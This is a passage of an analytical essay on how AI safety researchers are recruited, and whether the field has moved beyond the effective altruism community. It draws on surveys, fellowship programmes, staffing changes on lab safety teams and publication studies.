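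These figures show that the sample was not made up of beginners, but much of the criticism still applies. Only about 40 per cent of the alignment researchers had been involved for two years or more, and most were under 30. The company also offered to donate $40 to a charity chosen by each eligible respondent. Of the 93 alignment researchers whose donations it made, 63 chose AI Safety Camp or MATS, both of which train newcomers. This is only weak evidence about the respondents' backgrounds, because people may choose a charity for many reasons. None of the employers that respondents chose to name was a government body, although the UK institute had existed since 2023.

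AE Studio's survey probably underrepresents both senior people and people who never visit the two forums. The second problem matters more here because it would inflate the share of people recruited through the community. The shortage of senior people would not bias that share in any obvious direction, since the most senior people in the field include both early community members and long-established professors.

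Recruiting survey respondents through a conference gives a very different picture of the field. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about research with human subjects. They recruited most of them through the annual conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI, and accepted anyone who said their research was relevant to safety or ethics. About 71 per cent worked in academia, whereas universities employ 17 per cent of the staff in McAleese's headcount. Only 32 did mainly technical research, and most of the others studied governance or the effects of AI on people and society.

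Bo and colleagues report their respondents' sector, region, research area and experience. Respondents had an average of 4.4 years of experience, which implies that the average respondent started around the end of 2021. So even in a sample that drew little on EA websites, many people had entered the field before the hiring that is supposed to have diversified it. But we can't tell from these facts how any respondent entered. A political scientist in the sample could have come to AI through a student EA group ten years ago, or could have first heard of effective altruism from a colleague at the conference.

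Surveys of AI experts in general reach even fewer of the relevant people. Severin Field surveyed 111 experts in 2025, and only about ten of them (9 per cent) came from AI safety. He studied how familiar experts were with AI safety ideas, which is also a poor guide to how they were recruited. A sceptical professor may know the arguments for existential risk well from years of attacking them, and a security engineer who protects a lab's models from theft may never have read them.

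### Former effective altruists and people who never used the name

Some people recruited through the EA community later stop calling themselves EAs. A survey that asks whether people identify as EAs doesn't count them, so it overstates any fall in the share recruited through the community. Ahmed's acquaintances in the Bay Area are an example, but we can't tell from them how common this is.

In its alignment survey, AE Studio asked respondents what distinguished a typical alignment researcher from, among others, a typical effective altruist or rationalist. According to the company's summary, which it based on a language model's synthesis of the written answers, respondents thought alignment researchers stood out for their scientific backgrounds and practical engagement with technical problems. The company had found almost all of these respondents through LessWrong and the EA Forum, so people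 can read the community's websites and still see their profession as separate from the community. The answers don't prove that any respondent had given up a label they once used, but they are indirect evidence that the label is an unreliable sign of where people came from.

The EA Survey can't show what fraction of AI safety staff have some connection with effective altruism (EA), because everyone in its sample has one. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, which draws on about 1,850 responses, highly engaged respondents wanted to give 38.9 per cent of resources to longtermist causes, which include work on AI risk, compared with 29.7 per cent among the less engaged. Concern about AI evidently remains strong among committed effective altruists.

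The 2024 survey also had a smaller sample than the 2022 one. Some earlier respondents may have left the movement, others may have tired of surveys, and people with jobs in AI safety may no longer think a questionnaire for effective altruists is meant for them. Only the last of these would be relabelling, and the drop in responses alone does not show how much each contributed.

Some people recruited through the effective altruism community may no longer call themselves effective altruists. We could correct an identity survey for this if we knew what fraction of community recruits still used the label. If hardly any direct hires use it, we can estimate the community-recruited share of staff by dividing the fraction of all staff who use the label by the fraction of community recruits who do. With 30 per cent of staff using the label, the estimate is 40 per cent if three-quarters of community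 recruits still use it and 60 per cent if half do.

People can also enter the field through the community without ever having had the label, because some of the community's entry points now use other names. Bergal's essay includes short accounts of how nine people entered the field. She warns that she partly cherry-picked them, so they can't show how common any route is. But they are useful for testing definitions because they include details that surveys leave out.

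Five of the nine accounts mention effective altruism (EA). Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, discovered it as a teenager through Harry Potter fan fiction about rationality and later spent time with the EA group at Cambridge. Catherine Brewer found 80,000 Hours online before university and then joined the Oxford group. The other four accounts don't mention EA. Adam Kaufman joined a reading group run by the Harvard AI Safety Team, made most of his close friends there, and went on to MATS and then to Redwood Research, a safety non-profit in Berkeley. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, met weekly with a few students in a Harvard dining hall to talk about existential risk, before the university had a formal AI safety team.

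A researcher who looked for the words "effective altruism" would therefore report that five of the nine entered the field through the community, while one who looked for EA or rationalist groups, books, events and programmes would probably report all nine. When Wu arrived at Harvard, someone gave him *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by Toby Ord, one of the founders of effective altruism. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the testing organisation Apollo Research, received a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. He later did safety research with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker.

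As far as the accounts show, these four people haven't changed how they label themselves. But a survey that asks about identity could still miss how they entered the field. It could also miss people who joined through community-building efforts that, Todd reported, had switched from EA to AI safety. Such a switch would fit Bergal's impression that people now encounter AI safety directly.

However, as AI safety groups grow, some will have organisers who were never effective altruists and reading lists that draw little from the movement. Counting everyone who passes through such a group as community-recruited would make the claim about diversification almost impossible to confirm, since only people who had never met anybody else interested in the subject would count as outsiders. A fair test would look at who started the group, what its members read and whom it introduced them to, but a survey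 that asks only for the group's name won't collect that information.

Questions about engagement avoid some of these problems because they cover what people do as well as how they identify. The highest level on the scale Rose used is for people who are heavily involved in the community, perhaps through a job at an "EA-aligned organization". But employees may disagree about whether their employer is one. Two people with the same history and job at a lab could choose different levels, and one of them could choose a lower level a few years later because the lab had started to describe itself differently.

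### MATS and other training programmes

Training programmes make classification even harder, because many people attend one after a student group or an ordinary career and before a job in the field. MATS, which Ryan Kidd directs, pairs trainees with experienced researchers who supervise their research for a limited period. Bergal's team funds MATS, which was formerly called SERI MATS, after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative.

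Three of the nine people in her essay went through MATS, and all three had already encountered the community or its ideas. Kidd read LessWrong at school and helped to run the EA group at the University of Queensland while studying for a doctorate in physics. He took part in the MATS pilot before joining its organisers. Kaufman came from the Harvard group. Hobbhahn had studied machine learning to prepare for safety work, and already had his grant when he started MATS in early 2023.

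Hobbhahn told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he developed his research plans and found people to start the organisation with. MATS therefore had a very large effect on his career, though it didn't bring him into the field. People naming their most important influences in the career survey may similarly name the programme that got them a job and leave out the book that first interested them years earlier. Only 6 of the 329 respondents named MATS in 2023, but the survey mostly covered the years before MATS's recent growth, so that figure is a poor guide to the programme's importance now.

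Replying to AE Studio, a MATS representative reported that the programme had 4.6 male applicants for each female applicant for winter 2023–24 and 2.6 for summer 2024. The representative took this as a sign of a large recent change in who was entering the field. Such a quick change could well mean that MATS was drawing applicants from new sources. It would fit equally well with MATS attracting more applicants from the EA movement, since the representative also noted that the new ratio was closer to the two to one in AE Studio's sample of effective altruists. We would need to know what the applicants had done before they applied to choose between these explanations.

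How we classify trainees can affect the count more than any other decision. In an example with invented numbers, a field has 400 people in 2022, 320 of them community-recruited and none trained by a programme like MATS. By 2025 it has 1,100 people, 300 of whom have been through such a programme. Of those 300, 180 belonged to an EA or rationalist group before they applied. Half of the other 800 are community-recruited.

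| How we class the 300 trainees | Community-recruited people in 2025 | Share of 1,100 | Fall since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All community-recruited | 700 | 64% | 16 points |
| Only the 180 with earlier ties | 580 | 53% | 27 points |
| All direct hires | 400 | 36% | 44 points |

Two researchers with identical records could therefore report either that community recruits are still a clear majority of the field after a modest fall, or that their share has fallen steeply to little more than a third. Better sampling would not reduce this disagreement, because it comes entirely from the definition each researcher uses.

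The last row is the hardest to defend. It counts people as direct hires if their final step was an ordinary job application, so Kaufman, who came through a campus safety group and a retreat, would be a direct hire at Redwood. The first row errs in the opposite direction, because it includes an experienced engineer who had already decided to move into safety and used the programme to learn the techniques.

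The middle row is closest to right, but it leaves out people who became interested in AI risk through the programme itself. A machine learning student with no particular interest in AI risk might apply to MATS for the supervision and stipend, and finish wanting to work only on AI risk. Whether she counts as community-recruited depends on whether MATS is still an EA or rationalist programme. Its origins and funding suggest that it is, at least for the early groups of trainees. The case for counting her is weaker if she applies now, as she might to any other research fellowship, and her supervisor works at a large company.

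Similar problems arise with other programmes, some of them larger. 80,000 Hours credits BlueDot Impact, which Bergal's team also funds, with nearly 1,000 course graduates in full-time AI safety roles. In a field of 3,000 people, the decision whether to count these graduates as community-recruited would change that group's share by about 33 percentage points. Taking a course is even weaker evidence of how someone entered the field than doing a fellowship, because people can take a course at any stage. A civil servant might enrol a month after her department moved her to AI policy.

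Adding up the alumni of several programmes would overstate the programmes' share of the workforce, because some people attended more than one. Brewer took a summer fellowship in Cambridge and then a second one at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Kidd took an AI safety course before MATS, so both would be counted twice.

Programmes could collect better information by asking on their application forms how applicants came to the field and what they will do if rejected, before the programme can influence their answers. Organisers could then check what happened to the people they rejected. If most of them found safety jobs anyway, the programme was mainly training people who were already entering the field, and we should class its alumni by whatever first interested them in it.

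## Safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Frontier labs employ only about a tenth of the people in McAleese's headcount. When OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in July 2023, it publicly appealed to machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment to join. It dissolved the team ten months later, and by then many of its long-term safety staff were leaving. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also enlarged their safety teams. At all three companies, it is much easier to find out who led the safety work than how the other staff came to it.

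### OpenAI

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave itself four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, had made his name in deep learning as a student of Geoffrey Hinton. Leike, the head of alignment, had a doctorate in reinforcement learning and had worked on safety at DeepMind.

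The first members of OpenAI's Superalignment team came from its previous alignment team and other teams at the company, so the launch itself brought nobody new into OpenAI. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike said the team had about 20 people. He thought it might reach 30 by the end of the year but probably wouldn't pass 100 within the project's four years, because he wanted AI systems to eventually do most of the research.

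Leike described the jobs in more detail to 80,000 Hours that August. He expected to hire at least ten people by the end of the year. He said most of the people he was trying to hire hadn't worked on alignment, because so few people had, and that newcomers might even be better because they had a fresh perspective. He didn't require a doctorate. A scientist from another field who had spent six months reimplementing machine learning papers could apply, as could a machine learning engineer at an ordinary tech company. Applicants sent in a CV and explained why they wanted the work, then had coding or machine learning interviews and a "culture fit" interview.

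These criteria suit direct hiring, but Leike announced them on a podcast whose makers steer people towards work on AI risk. The host, Rob Wiblin, hoped the interview would bring the team many great applications. He ended the episode by offering listeners one-to-one career advice and described a new service that recommended some advisees to employers. An engineer who heard the episode, took the advice and got the job would be both a newcomer to alignment, as Leike described it, and a community recruit. Leike also said that applicants had to care about the problem, which people who had read about it for years on EA forums would have had little trouble showing.

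OpenAI hasn't published how many of the planned hires it made or where they came from. We can't work it out from the team's size either, since later counts cover a different group of people.

The size of OpenAI's safety workforce in 2023 also depends a lot on who is counted. Leike told 80,000 Hours that the Superalignment team had about 20 people, but that OpenAI probably had more than 100 working on alignment if he included everyone doing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. He recalled that three or five people had been doing it two years earlier. RLHF makes a model better behaved and easier to sell, and such commercially useful work probably attracted many engineers from ordinary careers. OpenAI's safety workforce may therefore already have diversified before Superalignment existed if RLHF staff are counted, but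 it may hardly have changed if they are not.

#### The departures of 2024

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI said it was integrating their group across its research efforts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that the company told reporters the integration had begun "weeks ago", which would mean it started before the resignations. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, became scientific lead for alignment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*.

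Leike complained publicly that safety had lost out to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Five people familiar with the team's work confirmed his account to Fortune (2024). Such grievances could drive out anyone who had joined to work on the long-term problem, whether they first heard about it from an EA group or a recruiter.

There are two main counts of the safety staff who left OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* relays Vox's count of at least seven people who had worked on the safety of future, highly capable AI and had left since November 2023. They included Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, whom OpenAI dismissed. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reports a larger count from Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024. He estimated that about 30 people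 had worked on issues related to the safety of artificial general intelligence and that about 16 remained by August. The two counts overlap, so we can't add them.

Kokotajlo's figures are one former employee's recollection, and he had strong views about the company. OpenAI's reply to Goldman didn't address the numbers. Kokotajlo's group of 30 isn't the Superalignment team, since it apparently included governance staff like him. By October, Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left, which is a much broader description than his. If 14 people left a safety workforce of 100, counting the RLHF staff as Leike had done, OpenAI lost 14 per cent of its safety staff, compared with 47 per cent if the total was Kokotajlo's 30.

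The departures did not necessarily make the remaining staff more diverse. Take a team of 30 in which 24 people, or 80 per cent, are community-recruited, and let 14 of them leave:

| Who leaves | Community-recruited staff among the 16 left | Share | Share if direct hires fill all 14 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 community recruits | 10 | 63% | 33% |
| 11 community recruits and 3 direct hires | 13 | 81% | 43% |
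| 8 community recruits and all 6 direct hires | 16 | 100% | 53% |

The 80 per cent figure is an assumption, but the comparison between the columns doesn't depend much on it. Departures alone could have moved the share in either direction. Replacing the leavers with direct hires would have lowered it in every case, but we have no figures for such replacements.

Effective altruists may well have been a majority of the people who left, but they were not the only ones. Aschenbrenner had worked for the FTX Future Fund, and Kokotajlo for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group with roots in effective altruism. Sutskever and Schulman had built their careers in mainstream deep learning.

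Some of those who left stayed in the field. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, although Schulman left a few months later. When a community recruit moves between labs, the share of community recruits can fall at the first lab and rise at the second without changing across the field. Press reports about one company's departures are therefore a poor guide to the makeup of the field.

OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 a year later. Fortune (2024) contrasted the new staff, who often came from product, sales and marketing, with earlier employees from "AI research or safety communities". This is good evidence that people from those communities became a smaller share of OpenAI's staff. It isn't evidence that the safety teams changed, because sales staff, for example, aren't part of the AI safety workforce.

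#### The teams that followed

OpenAI kept reorganising its safety work. In October 2024 it disbanded its AGI Readiness team and distributed the staff among other teams. It created a mission alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it in early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. The team's seven employees moved elsewhere in the company. These changes altered how many people worked in units with "safety" or "alignment" in the name, but not necessarily who did the work. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some people from the Superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects.

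OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause severe harm, is the clearest sign of recruitment from academia. OpenAI set it up in 2023 under Aleksander Madry, a machine learning professor on leave from MIT. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved the team in July and moved senior employees to other teams. *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for cyber, biological and other risks all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) also treats the closure as disputed. A researcher counting safety staff by team name would have included or excluded the whole group depending on which account they believed.

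Jain had taken over that summer from Johannes Heidecke. Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). OpenAI placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, who had earlier worked on safer dialogue models at DeepMind. Their promotions are weak evidence of whether OpenAI was finding new kinds of people, because Heidecke started before the hiring that is supposed to have changed the field and Glaese already had safety experience.

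Chloé Bakalar was the clearest outsider among the leaders of this period. Reportedly OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, she left in 2026 after less than a year, according to Tom's Guide. Her departure at least shows that not everyone who leaves is a Superalignment veteran.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three more people from its safety and alignment teams: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they said the company was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, while OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. A company that distrusted such contacts would tend to lose people with strong community networks, but three contested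 dismissals aren't enough to establish that OpenAI distrusts them.

Of the three people OpenAI hired, Balesni had previously worked at Apollo Research and Korbak at the UK AI Security Institute, so at least two were already in the field. Labs can hire this way for years without changing how people in the field as a whole were first recruited.

### Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and their links to effective altruism are well documented. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has a doctorate in biophysics and had worked on AI at Baidu and Google. He had also been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. His sister and co-founder Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025.

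Much of Anthropic's early money came from people connected to effective altruism. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk, led its first investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second in 2022. But investors don't usually choose a company's researchers, so this is weak evidence about the staff. Kevin Roose provided more direct evidence in the *New York Times*. He spent time at Anthropic in 2023, when it had about 160 employees, and reported that many of the early hires were effective altruists, though he gave no percentage.

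Anthropic has since grown much larger, with annual revenue reportedly rising from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, according to ETV Bharat. Growth like that requires hiring many engineers, salespeople and managers, and EA groups could have supplied only a small part of them. The community-recruited share of the whole company has therefore almost certainly fallen. As with OpenAI, we can't infer from this how the share changed on the safety teams, where people from the community have most reason to apply.

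Anthropic's leaders have also distanced themselves from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she didn't identify with the terminology, which she thought was rather outdated. Critics found this hard to reconcile with the company's history. Her remark was about terminology, though, so it doesn't show how people came to work there.

Anthropic's requirements for safety jobs are a little less open than those Leike described in 2023. Its advertisements for alignment researchers have asked for strong engineering or research experience and some familiarity with technical AI safety research. An engineer from a bank could gain that familiarity in a few weekends of reading, but someone who had been through a student safety group or a fellowship like MATS would already have it and would probably know people on the team.

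In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal lists Anthropic's safety teams among employers whose recent hires she thinks could often found organisations that bring people into AI safety. She presumably doesn't think this of engineers new to the subject, so her opinion suggests that in 2026 these teams were still hiring many people who knew the community well. She may, however, simply know those hires best.

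The Anthropic Fellows Program, which began in late 2024, is hard to classify as either direct hiring or recruitment through existing safety organisations. Anthropic pays fellows to do several months of safety research under its own researchers, partly so that people with engineering experience in industry can learn research skills. That looks like direct hiring with a training period. For later rounds, however, Anthropic had Constellation manage the applications and interviews. Constellation is a research centre in Berkeley that hosts many safety organisations and receives money from Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving. An engineer who applied after seeing the advertisement on Anthropic's website would effectively be a direct hire, but another applicant might have heard about the programme at Constellation.

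#### The 150 engineers

In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. A year earlier, McAleese had estimated that its technical safety teams had 40 full-time equivalents. Counting those engineers as safety staff would bring the total to about 190, so Anthropic's safety workforce would appear to have grown almost fivefold without any new hires.

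The effect on the community-recruited share would be just as large. If all 40 original staff were community-recruited and none of the engineers were, the share would fall from 100 to 21 per cent. This could happen without a change in hiring policy, and the company could reverse it by moving the engineers back to their products.

Whether 190 is a reasonable number depends on what the engineers do. Most definitions of safety include protecting a model from theft, because whoever ends up with a stolen model could remove its safeguards. They usually don't include keeping a service running during busy periods. Few people would have called privacy AI safety in 2022. If a third of the engineers worked on protecting models and we counted only those engineers, the total would be 90 and the lowest possible share 44 per cent.

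The reassignment was more than a trick of counting, though, because an engineer who moves from a chat interface to model security is doing different work. If she stays there for years, the field has gained someone. She is probably a direct hire, too, unless she joined Anthropic for its safety mission and took whatever job was open. Leike had encouraged people to do this at OpenAI, telling 80,000 Hours listeners who cared about alignment to apply there "in whatever role". Some of the 150 product engineers may therefore be community recruits.

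### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's safety team has published its growth rates, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has done in a comparable form. In August 2024, Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan wrote on the Alignment Forum that their AGI safety and alignment team had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by 37 per cent so far in 2024. The team was therefore 1.9 times as big as at the start of 2023. The post didn't give the number of people.

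McAleese estimated that the team had 30 people in 2025. If it had the same number in August 2024, the growth rates imply that it had about 16 at the start of 2023. If it had 40 in August 2024, it would have started with about 21. In either case, the team nearly doubled in 20 months, but the gain of roughly 14 to 19 people was small for a field of a thousand or more.

The growth rates also limit how far the team's make-up could have changed. If nobody left, people who were there at the start of 2023 made up about 53 per cent of the team in August 2024, and newcomers the other 47 per cent. If 80 per cent of the original team was community-recruited, the final share would be between 42 per cent, if every newcomer was a direct hire, and 89 per cent, if none was. A more moderate guess, that half the newcomers were community-recruited, gives 66 per cent. Departures would widen the range, as would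 transfers within Google, which had merged its two main AI research groups in 2023 and had thousands of researchers who could move to safety without being recruited from outside.

The team recruits in several ways that favour different people. It advertises research scientist and engineer posts on the company's careers pages, where anyone can find them, and Shah has also announced vacancies on the Alignment Forum, whose readers are mostly already in the field. People also enter through internships. Neel Nanda interned at DeepMind soon after his degree, and told Bergal that his work there hadn't achieved much but that the internship had made safety research feel like a real career. He is now a senior research scientist at DeepMind and supervises trainees through MATS, so he could bring others in by the same route.

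Anca Dragan was a robotics professor at Berkeley before she came to lead AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and Rohin Shah, another safety leader at the company, earned his doctorate at Berkeley. But both worked with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which receives money from Open Philanthropy and has trained several prominent safety researchers. Dragan's appointment was therefore both direct hiring from a university and promotion from within the existing field.

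### Doctorates and community ties

The companies don't say how their staff came to work on safety, and qualifications are an unreliable guide. A doctorate in machine learning and several papers at academic conferences don't establish that a researcher came through ordinary scientific recruitment, and some of the best-known people in the field did not. Leike held a fellowship at Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford between his doctorate and his job at DeepMind. Shah ran student EA groups at two universities as a graduate student.

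Some people pursue a doctorate because of their community ties. Marius Hobbhahn began his in machine learning to prepare for safety work, but to a recruiter reading his CV in 2022 he would have looked like an ordinary machine learning student. He left to found Apollo Research rather than join a lab, though others with similar plans did join labs.

An ordinary job can also be part of such a plan. Leike told 80,000 Hours that people in the EA community worried too much that taking engineering jobs would speed up AI. He advised them to build up their skills in such jobs and switch to alignment later. Someone who followed this advice in 2023 and moved to a lab's safety team in 2025 would have two years of product engineering on her CV, and nothing there to show that the safety job had been her goal all along.

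Nanda nearly became a case of this kind. He expected to go into finance and almost took a full-time job at Jane Street, a trading firm. A call with 80,000 Hours had already persuaded him to explore safety work and put him in touch with people doing it at labs. He did three safety internships in a row instead, then accepted an offer from Anthropic. If he had spent a few years at Jane Street first, he would look like a trader a lab had recruited from finance.

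A doctorate may still be some evidence of how a person was recruited. In a hypothetical lab with 100 safety staff, 60 were recruited through the community and 40 were hired directly. Half of the community recruits and 70 per cent of the direct hires have machine learning doctorates, so 30 of the 58 people with doctorates came through the community. Learning that someone has a doctorate therefore only slightly lowers the chance that she came through the community, from 60 to 52 per cent. Classing all 58 as direct hires would put the community-recruited share of staff at 42 per cent at most.

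The lack of a doctorate doesn't indicate a researcher's background either. Leike's team didn't require a doctorate, so a researcher without one might be a self-taught physicist from a Berkeley reading group or an engineer from a phone company.

Labs may attract fewer recruits from the community than other employers do, because some people in it think that working for a lab does harm by helping the company build more dangerous systems. One commenter on Bergal's essay hoped that recent recruitment efforts would produce few new lab employees and called that "a plus not a minus". If many people who share this view go to non-profits or governments instead, labs will have to recruit from outside the community. But Nanda and Leike evidently decided that labs were a good place to do safety work, as did Gabriel Wu, whom several people persuaded to join OpenAI after his time with the Harvard safety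 group.

### What public profiles could add

No company publishes how its safety staff entered the field, or what share of them it hired from training programmes. None has kept to one published definition of safety staff over several years. Even a definition based on who does the work would have to deal with people who do safety work inside a lab but aren't its employees. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models from within the company. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months.

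Outsiders could gather some of the missing data from public profiles. They could collect names from safety papers and the reports that companies publish with new models, then look up each person's earlier jobs, degrees, fellowships and forum posts. Two people could independently sort the profiles into three groups: people with a clear community tie before their first safety job, people with a clear ordinary career and no visible tie, and people with too little public information to judge. Repeating this for papers from 2022, 2024 and 2026 would give a first rough estimate of the trend.

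It would work fairly well for someone like Wu, who directed a student safety group, and for people who list MATS on their CVs. It would also show whether a hire came from another safety organisation or had no earlier safety work, which would be enough to test whether labs are mostly exchanging staff. The dates matter because an engineer who starts posting on the Alignment Forum a year after joining a lab may have picked up the habit from colleagues, so her posts aren't evidence of how she was recruited.

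The names would be a biased sample. The announcement of the Superalignment team named only Sutskever, Leike and Aschenbrenner, out of about 20 members. Journalists tend to name people who resign or lose their jobs much more often than colleagues who stay. Engineers who build monitoring systems or protect models from theft publish less than researchers and are probably more likely to be direct hires. A study based on papers would miss them and overstate the community's share.

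Profiles would have the opposite bias for the people they do cover, because they rarely mention a book, a podcast episode or a call with a careers adviser, all of which have moved people into this field. People can also remove community ties from their profiles, and some had reason to after FTX collapsed. Suppose 60 per cent of a lab's safety staff were community-recruited in both 2022 and 2026, but the proportion of those recruits with visible ties on their profiles fell from 80 to 60 per cent. The study would report that the community-recruited share of staff fell from 48 to 36 per cent, even though it had stayed the same.

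Interviewing a random sample of 50 people from the list would help to correct for this. Researchers could ask how each person came to the field and compare the answers with their profiles to estimate what proportion of ties the profiles miss, and whether that proportion differs between earlier and later recruits. The companies could collect this information more easily by adding one question to the form new safety staff fill in on their first day.

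## University research groups and who publishes on AI safety

Academics leave a better public record than company staff, because they publish under their own names and usually name their employer. McAleese's lists miss many of them, but anyone can download conference proceedings and count the people who write about AI safety. These counts show that academic safety research has grown very quickly, but they are much less useful for finding out whether the researchers came from outside the effective altruism and rationalist communities.

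### How a publication study counts people

A publication study starts with a large set of papers and a rule for deciding which are about AI safety. The researchers list everyone who wrote a paper that meets the rule, and some then link any two people who have written together. A dense cluster in the resulting network suggests a group of regular collaborators.

The method for choosing safety papers also determines who counts as a safety researcher. Analysts can search for keywords, take papers from particular conferences or journals, or include everything that particular organisations publish. Three recent studies combine these methods differently.

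For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. The search returned many irrelevant papers, so they used a language model to remove those mainly about other topics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. Of these papers, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both.

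For *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts, following written definitions rather than keywords. "Safety" meant aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Work on making narrower systems robust or explaining their decisions went into a separate class for reliability. This process identified 2,182 safety papers. The study's weakest step was the final check on whether safety was a main goal of each paper. A second model's results matched 85 per cent of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance.

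The two definitions of AI safety cover very different sets of papers. Silva and Oduro's collection includes 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller count as safety, but Silva and Oduro's model classed only 27 per cent of these as safety. It classed 31 per cent as reliability, 32 per cent as general machine learning and 10 per cent as ethics. Many of the people who wrote these other papers would presumably not count as safety researchers under Silva and Oduro's definition.

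For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) could collect ethics papers from two specialist conferences, but they found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to safety. They instead combined an earlier collection of peer-reviewed safety papers with work from 35 sources, most of them labs and research groups, for a total of 1,780 papers.

Their list extends well beyond the EA movement, with entries such as Meta, RAND, the Montreal institute Mila and two groups at Tsinghua University in Beijing. But it also includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Redwood Research, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, all much smaller than Meta. Anyone making such a list would think of Meta, but a small group is included only if somebody involved has heard of it. Community organisations have an advantage because people write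 about them on the forums, where, say, a five-person group in Turin that studies safe control systems probably gets less attention.

The last entry on the list is a group of individual researchers, whom Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took from an online review of technical safety work that Stephen McAleese co-wrote. His headcount and this collection of papers therefore share a source, so we should expect similar judgments in both about who belongs to the field.

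Studies based on conferences have the opposite bias. Much safety research appears only as preprints and blog posts, which Roytburg and Miller and Silva and Oduro both left out. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added preprints for this reason. Four invented researchers show how much the choice of method matters:

| Researcher | *Mind the Gap!* | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | *Whose Safety?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor who makes image classifiers robust and publishes at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference | Counted | Counted only if in the earlier collection | Not counted as safety |
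| Redwood researcher who publishes only preprints | Not counted | Counted | Not counted |
| Student with one conference paper on tricking chatbots into breaking their rules | Counted, but left out of the network | Probably not counted | Counted |
| Engineer who publishes on safe control at robotics conferences | Not counted | Counted only if in the earlier collection | Not counted |

The Redwood researcher is the most likely of the four to have been recruited through the community, and she would appear only in the study that used a list of organisations.

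### Did the growth come from outside?

In Roytburg and Miller's collection, 9,634 people had written only safety papers, about 16 times the 604 technical FTEs in McAleese's headcount. About 2,600 remain under Silva and Oduro's narrower definition, assuming authors drop out at the same rate as papers. Most academics also teach and work on other subjects. If these people spent a fifth of their time on safety, they would add up to roughly 530 FTEs, nearly as many as McAleese's 604. This estimate is very rough, and some of the 2,600 work at organisations he had already counted.

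The growth figures support the same conclusion. Silva and Oduro found 34 safety papers in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Part of the recent rise came from the conferences nearly doubling in size between 2023 and 2025, but safety's share of accepted papers also rose over that period, from 1.5 to 6.4 per cent. McAleese's technical total only doubled between 2022 and 2025, partly because he counted more generously. The staff of established safety organisations could hardly have written eight times as many conference papers in two years, so many of the new papers probably came from people who weren't on his lists.

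The topics also suggest that newcomers came from ordinary computer science. Of the 2,182 papers, 761 are on interpretability, 422 are on red-teaming (attacking a model to find out how it misbehaves) and 398 are on training models to behave as intended. Many language researchers would have taken up the last two topics without help from a movement once chatbots became the main thing to study. Community organisations are known for work on scheming and deception, methods for controlling untrustworthy models, biological risk and tests for dangerous capabilities, but these subjects together account for only 28 papers.

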